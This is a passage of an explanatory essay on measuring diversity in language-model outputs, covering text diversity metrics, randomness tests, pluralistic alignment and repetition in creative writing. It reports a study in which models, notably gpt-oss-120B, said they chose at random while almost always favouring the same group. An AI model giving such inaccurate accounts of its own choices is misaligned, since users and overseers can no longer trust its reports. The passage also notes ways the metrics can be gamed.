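The Vendi score uses the formula for the effective number of answers, with eigenvalues in place of probabilities. If every pair of answers were either identical or completely unrelated, the eigenvalues would be the shares of the different answers. Sixteen answers split evenly between two unrelated texts therefore have a Vendi score of 2. For random digits, with different digits treated as unrelated, the Vendi score would be the effective number of digits. The two families of measure therefore share much of their mathematics. But stories, unlike digits, can be partly alike, so comparing them requires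 an embedding model to estimate how similar they are.

NLI diversity measures how much answers imply or contradict each other. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The similarity of two answers is the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions. Diversity is one minus the average similarity, so it is 0 if all the answers imply each other, 1 if they are unrelated and above 1 if they tend to conflict. NLI models learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one answer with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on. If the answers are unrelated stories, it's unclear what a contradiction between their fifth sentences would mean.

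As Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) explain in *I've Seen How This Goes*, NoveltyBench groups the functionally equivalent answers in a sample and counts the groups. A trained classifier, which is 79% accurate, decides whether two answers are equivalent. NoveltyBench also has a utility score, which combines the variety of the answers with their usefulness.

### A small example

Suppose a model writes three endings for a story: "The old dog died", "That elderly hound passed away" and "An aged canine drew its last breath". They describe the same event, but their 16 words are all different. Three other endings, "The old dog died", "The old dog barked" and "The old dog escaped", share three of their four words but describe different events. The last four rows of the table assume a judge of meaning that makes no mistakes.

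| Score | Three paraphrases | Three different events |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 16/16 = 1.00 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Distinct-2 | 13/13 = 1.00 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| Self-BLEU, n-grams of up to three words (lower is more diverse) | 0 | 0.63 |
| SBERT diversity | 0 | above 0 |
| Vendi score | 1 | between 1 and 3 |
| NLI diversity | 0 | about 1 or more |
| Number of distinct answers | 1 | 3 |

The paraphrases score as more diverse on the word-based metrics and less diverse on the meaning-based ones. EAD is practically the same as distinct-n for texts this short. A real embedding model wouldn't give the paraphrases identical embeddings. If each pair had a cosine similarity of 0.9, SBERT diversity would be 0.1 and the Vendi score would be 1.34.

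### Diversity as surprise

The Decan score, which Khoriaty and colleagues proposed in June 2026, relies on the fact that a base model predicts a text better when its context contains similar ones. If the model being tested keeps generating the same story, the tenth version should be easy to predict from the first nine. The score doesn't use word counts or embeddings.

A base model, here called the scorer, reads the prompt and all n answers in a row. Its surprise at a piece of text is −log₂ of the probability it gave that text, measured in bits and divided by the text's length in bytes (a byte is one ordinary English letter). The surprise at the last answer, averaged over many random orderings, is a(n). On this measure alone, random characters would seem wonderfully diverse, because nothing helps to predict them. The formula therefore includes a coherence term, C, which is low when the scorer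 finds the answers implausible on their own:

Decan = C × a(n), where C = 2^(−h) and h is the average surprise per byte when the scorer sees each answer alone

Khoriaty and colleagues tested the score on artificial sets of ten answers, with the base version of Qwen2.5 3B as the scorer.

| Set of ten answers | Surprise at the last answer | Coherence | Decan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer in different words | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
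| Several different, coherent answers | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Several kinds of answer with scrambled words | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| A mixture of coherent and incoherent answers | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Random characters | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

The coherent and varied set scores higher than the paraphrases, and the coherence term removes pure noise. But the two sets with partly garbled answers score highest, and a diversity score should not rank them first. With the older GPT-2 as the scorer, the coherent set scored higher than the scrambled one (0.26 against 0.19), although the mixture still came first. Decan values are therefore comparable only if the scorer is the same. The number of answers must also be the same, because even a varied set becomes more predictable to the scorer after enough examples.

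### Checking the scores against people

There is no correct level of diversity for a set of stories, but researchers can test a diversity metric on pairs of sets where people would agree which is more diverse. In a benchmark by Tevet and Berant, crowd workers wrote five different continuations of a text, then paraphrased one of them five times. A good metric should distinguish the first kind of set from the second. Another part of the benchmark uses text that a model generated at different temperatures to test how closely a metric's scores follow the temperature.

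The table shows Khoriaty and colleagues' results for the prompt type on which Decan did best. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50.

| Test | Distinct-n | Sentence embeddings | Decan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different or paraphrased (accuracy) | 0.746 | 0.897 | 0.846 |
| The same, where word counts don't help (accuracy) | 0.514 | 0.850 | 0.785 |
| Temperature (rank correlation) | 0.917 | 0.747 | 0.847 |

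Distinct-n follows temperature best and human differences in content worst, while embeddings do the reverse. Tevet and Berant chose the sets in the second row so that distinct-n would be useless, so its low score there is expected. The first row is a fairer comparison, and embeddings still lead there by a wide margin. Decan trailed embeddings by 4% to 21% on all nine tasks of this kind. Even these results may overstate Decan's performance, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing its results on the whole benchmark.

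Temperature changes how evenly a model spreads its probability, which is also what a number test measures. A text metric that responds strongly to temperature therefore may not detect different ideas.

### The same stories, more diverse and less diverse

The largest disagreement in a real model comes from Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues applied four metrics to 16 answers to each prompt in WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts.

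| Metric | Base model | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SBERT diversity | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score (maximum 16) | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| NLI diversity | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

EAD more than tripled after post-training, SBERT diversity fell by almost two thirds, and NLI diversity in the Think model hardly changed. A researcher who used only one of these metrics could report a large gain, a large loss or almost no change in diversity. The Vendi score is consistent with SBERT diversity, but it uses the same embeddings, so it isn't independent evidence.

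Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the post-trained models express the same content in more varied words, much like the three sentences about the dog. But part of the rise may come from the base model repeating itself within single answers. EAD pools the n-grams of all 16 answers, so an answer that repeats itself lowers the score even if it has nothing in common with the other 15. Base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, and this one ran at 0.6. At its recommended settings, its EAD on the same task was 0.36, higher than 0.23 but still far below 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues checked whether output length explains their results, but they compared average lengths between tasks, not between models on the same task. Calculating EAD for each answer separately would show how much of the base model's low score comes from repetition within answers.

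An experiment on the older OLMo 2 7B gives some support to the idea that length or looping caused the word-count and embedding metrics to disagree on Olmo 3. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, stopped each answer after 100 tokens and cut all the answers to a prompt to the same length, which left a base model little room to loop. EAD, SBERT diversity and Decan then all showed the same loss after post-training. The models and prompts were different, so the experiment doesn't prove this explanation for Olmo 3, but it shows that the two kinds of metric can agree.

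In Olmo 3, SBERT diversity fell on all 15 tasks between the base model and the final Think model. EAD rose on ten of these tasks and fell on the other five, which include the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the programming problems of HumanEval.

Two diversity scores can disagree even when they use the same embedding model. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, SBERT diversity fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.15 for Think, but the Vendi score only fell from 2.2 to 2.0. If the base model's 16 answers had all been equally far apart, a distance of 0.32 would have given a Vendi score of 4.1. The lower actual score suggests that the answers formed a few tight groups, far from each other. The Think model's answers were closer together but more evenly spread. A third metric, NLI diversity, rose from 0.68 to 0.85 on the same task.

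### Point by point

| | Randomness tests | Text diversity metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | Exact, from probability theory | None that researchers agree on |
| Judge | None | None for word counts; otherwise an embedding model, classifier or scorer |
| Sample size | Hundreds of very short answers | Usually 10 to 16 long ones |
| Quality of answers | Matters only for validity | Errors and nonsense can raise the score |
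| Closed models | Counting works; exact probabilities need access to the model | All work from the text alone |
| Ways to cheat | Memorised digits, a call to a random number generator, training on coin flips | Synonyms, irrelevant details, a few incoherent answers |
| Relevance | Narrow, except in games, simulations and sampling | Covers the tasks people use models for |

The main advantage of randomness tests is that they have an exact target. A Vendi score of 2.6 for 16 stories indicates less diversity than a score of 6.9, but no calculation can show whether 2.6 is too low, about right or too high for what a user wants.

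Small samples distort both randomness tests and text diversity metrics, but the distortion is easier to correct in randomness tests. A researcher can calculate how uneven a hundred fair picks would look by chance and subtract that amount. With text, the number of possible ideas is unknown, and a small sample misses most of them when there are many. Ten draws from ten equally likely ideas contain 6.5 different ideas on average, compared with 9.6 from a hundred ideas and 9.96 from a thousand. Counting the distinct answers in ten samples can therefore distinguish a model with ten ideas from one with a hundred, but can barely distinguish one with a hundred from one with a thousand.

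The biggest problem with text diversity metrics is that a bad model can look diverse, because wrong answers can differ in many ways. On HumanEval, the Olmo 3 base model's SBERT diversity was 0.41 over all its programs but 0.12 among the correct ones. Number tests avoid this problem because every valid number is a correct answer. For stories, researchers would need a judge to remove the bad ones, and the judge's preferences would affect the measured diversity. A judge that scores familiar text higher may remove the most original stories along with the worst.

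Decan can score stories from closed models such as Claude, or from people, because it needs probabilities only from the scorer, which can be any open base model.

Randomness tests and text diversity metrics are both easy to game once a developer optimises for them. Abaskohi and colleagues warn against training on their own benchmark for this reason, and a model that calls a Python function for every random choice would get a perfect score without its writing becoming more varied. Among the text metrics, swapping in synonyms raises EAD, and the experiment with artificial sets shows that adding some garbled answers raises Decan. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on Gwern's website, argues that scores computed on one sample at a time are especially easy to game, and that benchmarks should look at many outputs together.

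The essay also proposes tasks that fall between the two families. In free association, a model lists whatever words or numbers come to mind, and the score is based on how many different ones it produces and how long it goes before repeating itself. Scoring requires no embedding model, and the task is closer to brainstorming than a coin flip is. But the score would favour models that avoid repetition. A process that draws at random from 100 equally likely words first repeats itself at about the 13th word on average, while a model that avoids its earlier words could list all 100. This may not be a flaw in a free association task, since the model isn't asked to be random, but it means that a high score isn't evidence of random behaviour.

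### Do the two families measure the same thing?

If scores on randomness tests predicted the diversity of a model's writing, a simple test with coins and digits could replace more laborious tests with stories. Abaskohi and colleagues looked for this link in seven models by comparing scores on UnpredictaBench, their benchmark of stated distributions, with scores on NoveltyBench and CREATE, a test of creative associations. The UnpredictaBench column gives KS@100, the percentage of problems on which 100 answers from the model pass a statistical test, and appears to cover only the text and code problems.

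| Model | UnpredictaBench | NoveltyBench, distinct answers in 10 | NoveltyBench, utility | CREATE, utility (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 35.7 | 3.71 | 3.43 | 9.88 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 2.88 | 3.27 | 8.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 2.65 | 3.11 | 5.83 |
| Mercury 2 | 9.0 | 2.47 | 2.89 | 5.14 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.0 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 8.31 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 3.3 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 6.13 |
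| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.8 | 6.74 | 2.81 | 3.09 |
| Correlation with UnpredictaBench | | −0.21 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The correlation was 0.75 with another setting of CREATE (p = 0.7). Abaskohi and colleagues take the positive correlations as a sign that sampling faithfully from a distribution is meaningfully related to creative generation.

Contrary to the other results, models that did better on UnpredictaBench tended to do slightly worse on NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers (a correlation of −0.21). This count is the only column that measures diversity by itself. Abaskohi and colleagues explain the result by saying that raw diversity isn't enough without an understanding of the distribution. They call the count a measure of lexical diversity, although NoveltyBench's classifier groups answers by function, not wording.

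The negative correlation depends on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Without it, the correlation across the other six models is +0.58. Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, about twice as many as any other model, and had the lowest utility. Presumably many of its answers differed because they were bad.

The positive correlations are also fragile. Nemotron and GPT-4o are far ahead of the others on UnpredictaBench and also lead on CREATE. Among the remaining five models, the correlation of 0.78 drops to 0.25, and the one with NoveltyBench utility drops from 0.65 to 0.06. Removing models after seeing the results is a poor way to estimate a correlation, but it shows how little can be concluded from seven models. The usual approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.07 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.78 and −0.83 to 0.64 for the correlation of −0.21. The data are compatible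 with a strong positive link between randomness and diversity, no link, or a fairly strong negative one.

### Why a correlation across models is weak evidence

Even a much larger sample of models would not show what causes the correlation. These seven models come from six developers and differ in size, design, data and post-training, and any general advantage could raise both scores. For example, a more capable model better understands a description of a Poisson distribution, and it also writes more useful answers, which raises its utility. The two scores would then correlate even if how a model flips coins were unrelated to how it writes stories. The correlation also depends on which models are included. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 15% and 5% on the full UnpredictaBench, are not among the seven. If they do well on CREATE, adding them would weaken the correlation, as Grok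 already does.

Differences between models can also hide the effect of post-training within each one. Suppose post-training raises one developer's model from 10 to 15 on the randomness test but reduces its distinct stories from 4 to 3. Another developer's model goes from 30 to 35 on the test and from 8 distinct stories to 7. Across the two base models and two post-trained models, higher randomness scores go with more varied stories. Within each pair, however, post-training raised the score and made the stories less varied. Testing whether randomness scores can track the loss of diversity in training therefore requires comparing each post-trained model with its own base model.

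In two cases, separate studies covered the same model. For Olmo 3 7B, the effective number of digits, in Gu and colleagues' figures, and the Vendi score for stories both fell by more than half. For OLMo 2 7B, Ansari found that number picks were much less even after post-training, and Khoriaty and colleagues found that Decan fell from 0.48 to 0.28 on general instructions. West and Potts also found that their base models did better on both random numbers and creative writing. Both kinds of diversity therefore tend to shrink with post-training. But all 15 of Ansari's pairs lost uniformity, so a model that loses story diversity would be expected to lose uniformity too, even if the two losses were unrelated. A better test of a link is whether the models that lose most on numbers also lose most on stories.

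### A design that would test the link

Such a study would test many base models, their post-trained versions and any intermediate checkpoints that developers have released. The researchers would run both kinds of task on each one at a temperature of 1 without truncation. For the randomness tasks, they would record the entropy of single number picks and the distance from a few stated distributions. For the text tasks, they would sample stories and open-ended answers and calculate several metrics, because a result that held for EAD but not for SBERT diversity would mean something different from one that held for both. They would then correlate the changes from base to post-trained model rather than the scores themselves, which removes any fixed advantage that one model family has over another.

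Holding quality fixed takes more work. Researchers could generate extra stories, for example 200 per prompt from every checkpoint, have a judge grade them, and keep the same number at each grade from every checkpoint. They would also cut the stories to equal length and drop prompts for which a base model can't produce enough good ones. They should report how many prompts they drop, because the remaining ones will lean towards easy prompts. Khoriaty and colleagues lost 111 of their 300 prompts just by requiring a common length of at least 50 bytes. It would also be sensible to repeat the analysis with a second judge, in case the selection depends on the first judge's taste.

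Starting with Ansari's 15 pairs would save work, since the number results already exist. However, 15 pairs would be enough to reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.67 or more. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 pairs, and more in practice, because so many of the pairs come from the same developer.

Even a strong correlation between the loss of randomness and the loss of text diversity could have a trivial cause, such as some developers post-training their models more heavily than others. Controlling for the stage and amount of training would help, but training a model only on coin flips and dice rolls would give more convincing evidence. If the model learned to flip fair coins but its stories stayed as similar to one another as before, then restoring randomness would not restore text diversity, though the same post-training could still have caused both losses.

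## What narrowing does to pluralism

People disagree about religion, taxes and how to bring up children, and a model can take account of this in more than one way. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three. Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable, and means presenting several reasonable views in one answer. Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a view when a user asks for it. Distributional pluralism means giving views in the proportions in which some group of people holds them:

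P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in group g who give that answer.

### What repeated sampling can detect

Sampling one prompt many times directly measures only distributional pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses a prompt that sorts answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". If a base model is asked whether cities should ban cars and says yes in half of its answers and no in the other half, it has an effective number of two stances. A post-trained model that sets out both sides every time has an effective number of one, because all its answers are sorted as "both". It has collapsed by any measure of stochastic diversity, yet each user now sees two views instead of one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the argument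 that ordinary post-training is compatible with Overton pluralism because longer answers typically include a few perspectives. Developers can also train for Overton pluralism directly, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model.

Repeated sampling is also a poor test of steerability, because a model could give the same opinion in response to every neutral prompt and still argue the opposite case on request. Testing steerability requires prompts that ask for particular views. Even for distributional pluralism, researchers need to measure both the entropy of the model's answers and their distance from survey results, which are only estimates.

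### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model to favour one view also makes it worse at expressing the other. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite poles of one of six cultural dimensions:

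- acceptance of hierarchy or a preference for equal standing
- individualism or collectivism
- avoidance or tolerance of uncertainty
- competitive achievement or care and quality of life
- long-term or short-term orientation
- indulgence or restraint

For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each pole, which makes twelve runs. They used supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They kept 1,536 questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

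They measured each model's default, steerability and recognition. The default is the answer the model prefers when the prompt specifies no view. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows instructions to take each side, and as recognised only if the model can match a description of each side to the right answer. Blind guessing would score 25% on both steerability and recognition, and always giving the trained answer would score zero.

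| Llama 3.1, test questions | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The model's default answers collapsed completely to one side, and it almost entirely lost the ability to choose the other side when told to. The results were nearly the same for questions about work and family, which the training questions never covered, so the model had learned a general preference, not just specific answers.

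The loss was much milder when the model wrote freely. A judge model rated its answers from 1 to 7, where 7 is full agreement with the requested view and 4 is neutral. When Dierking and colleagues asked for the view that training opposed, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. So a model that nearly always picked the wrong option in a multiple-choice test could still argue for the right one in its own words.

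A model's default output can collapse while the model remains steerable. With DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every training strength, but steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and fell below 25% at the strongest.

The RLHF runs also differed in how consistently the preference data favoured one side. When the data favoured one side on 75% of questions, the model at the strongest setting preferred that side by default 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous data (92%). With a 55/45 split, it did so 70% of the time. The reward model had turned the 75% majority into a nearly universal preference before the language model's training began. These percentages are less certain than those for fine-tuning, because at the strongest setting with unanimous data the models put only 41% of their probability on the two permitted answer letters.

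#### Can't or won't

A model might fail to give the requested view because it can't tell which answer expresses it, or because it refuses to give that answer. Most failures were of the first kind, since on most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the matching answer. Refusal explained only a small share. Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed models only to match answers to descriptions. This restored steerability while mostly preserving the default, as the table's last column shows.

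They don't claim to have proved that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so training on one might carry over to the other. Some of their figures also don't fit the explanation. Before training, Llama was steerable on more questions than it recognised. In a smaller experiment with American political survey questions, fine-tuning towards one group's positions lowered steerability from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

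One-sided training isolates a mechanism, but developers of deployed models combine many aims and kinds of data. Released models also lose steerability, but less dramatically. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as predicting a person's answers from their earlier ones. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven.

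### When a narrow default is right

Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be a useful fallback when a model knows nothing about the user. Their example is an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products but switches once it learns that the user is vegan. There is also a fairness argument for a narrow default. If 60% of people support a policy, a model that matches that split exactly will argue for the policy to six users in ten and against it to the other four, and none of them will know that chance decided which answer they got. Giving everyone the same balanced answer seems better for most conversations. The main concern is then whether users can move the model away from its default.

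For cases where a developer does want a mix of views, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target distribution q over stances, and training maximises:

average reward − (1/β) KL(π, π₀) − (1/η) KL(p, q)

The first two terms are the usual objective of reward training. In the last one, p is the distribution of stances in the model's answers, and a smaller η means a stronger pull towards the target. The best achievable share of each stance s is:

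p*(s) ∝ p_R(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α, where α = β / (β + η)

Here p_R is the share that ordinary reward training would produce. Suppose 60% of raters prefer view A and reward training with β = 10 would amplify this to 98%. With a 60/40 target and η = 1, view A's share would be 68%. The relative probabilities of answers that express the same view don't change.

In practice, the method pools the stances from all prompts related to a dimension, because estimating them separately for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest, without varying its stance on any single question. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target arguably more natural because it controls how often each view appears overall. But someone who cares about one particular question might still see only one side of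 it.

They tried the method twice on a Llama 3 8B model, rewarding one pole of one dimension while setting a target distribution for another. In the first run, the default probability of the rewarded pole, competitive achievement, rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the target on hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence on individualism fell only from 1.12 to 0.67. Most of that fall came from a drop in the share of neutral answers, from 24% to 14%. The target included no neutral answers, a category that covers answers that take both sides seriously. Training for distributional pluralism can therefore discourage the balanced answers that Overton pluralism requires.

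### Contested questions in Olmo 3

The training-stage study of Olmo 3 included PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, many of them about values. (It is unrelated to the training method of the same name.) Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's semantic diversity was 78% below the base model's on PRISM and 62% below it on average across all 15 tasks. They attribute the PRISM loss to the narrow fine-tuning data, as they do the Think line's other losses.

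Their contradiction score, NLI diversity, makes this harder to interpret. On PRISM, it stayed above 1 for Think, which means the answers still tended to conflict, but fell below 1 for Instruct. Think's answers may still take different sides in similar language, which embeddings could easily miss because "the tax is fair" and "the tax is unfair" share a topic and most of their words. Or they may just be incoherent; Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell which. Sorting the 16 answers to each question into yes, no, both and other would help, and would also show whether Instruct's answers had converged on one side or on a balanced position.

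### Choosing between people at random

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested whether models can avoid taking sides by choosing at random. They gave ten open models forced choices between social groups, without enough information to justify either answer. A simplified example is whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach mathematics. They presented the options in both orders and measured the parity gap, which is the percentage of choices for one side minus the percentage for the other. They then repeated the test after telling the models to answer randomly.

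| Parity gap for gender | Stereotypes, ordinary prompt | Stereotypes, told to be random | Toxic remarks, ordinary prompt | Toxic remarks, told to be random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 59 | 95 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59 | 35 | 97 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 65 | 3 | 85 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 57 | −5 | 88 | 22 |

Positive numbers mean the model favoured the stereotyped answer or attributed the toxic remark to a man. A gap of 92 means Llama chose the man about 96% of the time, despite the instruction. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that most models respond "anything but randomly", but the instruction clearly changed the behaviour of some. The gaps for gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 came close to zero on several benchmarks. A gap near zero doesn't prove randomness, though, because a model that always picked the first option would also score zero.

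Models sometimes wrote that they were choosing at random, without any such instruction. If that were true, they would favour the same group in both orders about half the time. In these cases, gpt-oss-120B favoured the same group in both orders 99.6% of the time for toxic remarks. A model's statement that it chose randomly is therefore poor evidence that it did. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training made these preferences stronger.

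### Would a number test predict narrower opinions?

The case for linking narrower random choices to narrower opinions is that both could come from the same mechanism. Reward training can turn a small preference into a large one, whether the answer is "7" or "raise taxes". Training models to vary their answers also carries over between tasks. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) used six kinds of random choice, including numbers, fruits and first names. Models they trained to spread their answers on five of these also became more varied on the sixth, but the study didn't cover opinions.

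The main reason to doubt that a number test can predict a model's opinions is that developers train opinions deliberately. They may teach a model to be neutral about elections and firm about vaccines, but few are likely to care which number it picks. A model could therefore have a strong favourite number and balanced politics, or the reverse. Results from narrow tests also generalize poorly, even to similar tests. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) scored 105 models on how unusual their answers were to requests such as "Name a tree", first with a one-word limit and then without it. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.58, although the questions were otherwise the same. To predict opinions, a number test would have to generalize to a much less similar task.

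*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. Before further training, a small post-trained Llama model's answers to American opinion questions were at an average distance of 0.22 from people's. Choosing the best temperature for each question halved this to 0.11. Temperature changes the spread of the answers but not their order, so about half of the error was in the spread, which a number test also measures. But the best single temperature for all questions only reduced the distance to 0.17, so the right correction varied by question. When Jo trained the model to match people's answers, the match also improved on new questions about the same or related topics, but not on questions about unrelated ones.

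Sorensen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They measured how far the same three pairs of models were from the correct distribution on Urn, a set of artificial random draws, and on two sets of opinion questions. The table gives Jensen–Shannon divergences, where zero is a perfect match.

| Base → post-trained | Urn (random draws) | GlobalOQA (opinions) | Habermas (opinions) |
|---|---|---|---|
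| Qwen3 14B | 0.059 → 0.198 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.127 → 0.434 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.071 → 0.185 | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.147 → 0.436 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.124 → 0.086 | 0.108 → 0.163 | 0.155 → 0.242 |

Sorensen and colleagues write that post-trained models did worse on all tasks, but Llama's random draws improved. Its match with people's opinions got worse on both sets, so someone who relied on the urn test alone would have wrongly concluded that post-training had done Llama no harm. The models did rank in the same order in all three columns, with Qwen's divergence increasing most, followed by Gemma's and then Llama's. With only three models, however, two unrelated tests would produce the same order one time in six.

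The choice of randomness test also matters. In Ansari's test, which asks for a number from 1 to 30, the same Llama pair's picks became far less even, so that test would have given a warning where the urn task did not. The urn task describes a random process to imitate, and a model that gets better at following descriptions may improve on it even as its unprompted preferences grow stronger. Opinion questions without a stated target are more like number picks in this respect. Number picks therefore seem the more promising warning sign, but nobody appears to have compared how number picks and opinions narrow across enough pairs of models to know how reliable the warning is.

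## What narrowing does to creative work

Variety and originality are easy to confuse in creative work, but variety describes a set of outputs, while originality describes how one output compares with what others have written. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 replies compared it to a river. If thirty people each asked one of these models, about 24 would get a river. Each of the 24 would see one competent metaphor, but a teacher marking all thirty would notice the repetition.

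Variety and originality can each exist without the other. Thirty different clichés would be varied but unoriginal, while a startling metaphor that a model gave to everyone would seem original to each reader until they compared responses. Repeated sampling measures only variety, so testing originality requires judges or a record of what others have written.

### Original poems and pleasant poems

West and Potts tested originality with four-line poems on four everyday topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones). For each topic, they used five poems from each of three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's post-trained version and the full Tulu version. Crowd workers compared the 15 poems two at a time, in separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Each contest had 60 comparisons, for 720 in all, and West and Potts used a statistical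 model to turn the comparisons into rankings.

| Contests won | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's post-trained version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. One of its coffee poems is about adenosine, receptors and synapses. West and Potts print it beside two poems by post-trained models, both of which mention aroma and the morning. The judges tended to prefer the more pleasant poems (an average rank correlation of 0.34), but their preferences had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08). Training on preferences like these would reward pleasantness but not originality.

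The experiment was small. Each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average, and one good poem was enough to win a contest. If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four originality contests about one time in 81, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But four topics are too few to show how general the result is. The mix of entries may also have helped the base model. Two thirds of the poems came from post-trained models with a similar style, so a base model's poem could stand out among them and still seem ordinary to someone who reads a lot of poetry.

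### Repetition within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations. 58% of the queries asked for creative content. For 100 of them, the researchers sampled 50 answers from each model at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings. Across the 25 models in the main analysis, one model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

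Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight different models on average.

Jiang and colleagues also gathered 31,250 human judgements: 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons between two answers, with 25 people judging each item. People often disagreed about which answer was better. Reward models and model judges agreed less well with people's average ratings when the answers were of similar quality. The researchers argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, which is one of the conditions under which reward training can collapse a model whose answers are fairly evenly spread. Some of the weaker agreement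 is expected statistically, however, because any noisy score correlates less with quality when the answers are so similar in quality.

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much the similarity figures prove. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same query only with answers to different queries, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. Two answers to the same query share a topic and often a format, so they will be much more similar than that even if their ideas differ. In the original data, same-query pairs with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2% of all same-query pairs exceeded 0.8 with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, which is a real excess but much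 smaller than the first comparison suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the description of the time metaphors as two clusters, rivers and weavers. Of the original models' answers, 90.2% mention a river and only 3.3% mention weaving, and many rarer images also appear. One answer therefore dominates more than the two-cluster description implies, but time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Asking for a fresh or unexpected metaphor reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but didn't reliably increase the number of different ideas.

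People might well choose the river too, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provides a human baseline for other requests. The study used 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, each answered by about three volunteers, and sampled 23 open models 50 times per prompt.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
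|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, which might have made the models' answers look more alike. But when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, a second measure, based on shared strings of characters, showed almost the same gap in similarity between one model's answers and those of different people. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

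The first row of the table compares one model with several people, which would be an unfair test of individual creativity. Davey and colleagues chose this comparison because most people hear from many other people but consult the same model, so its narrowness can affect everyone who uses it.

### Better stories of fewer kinds

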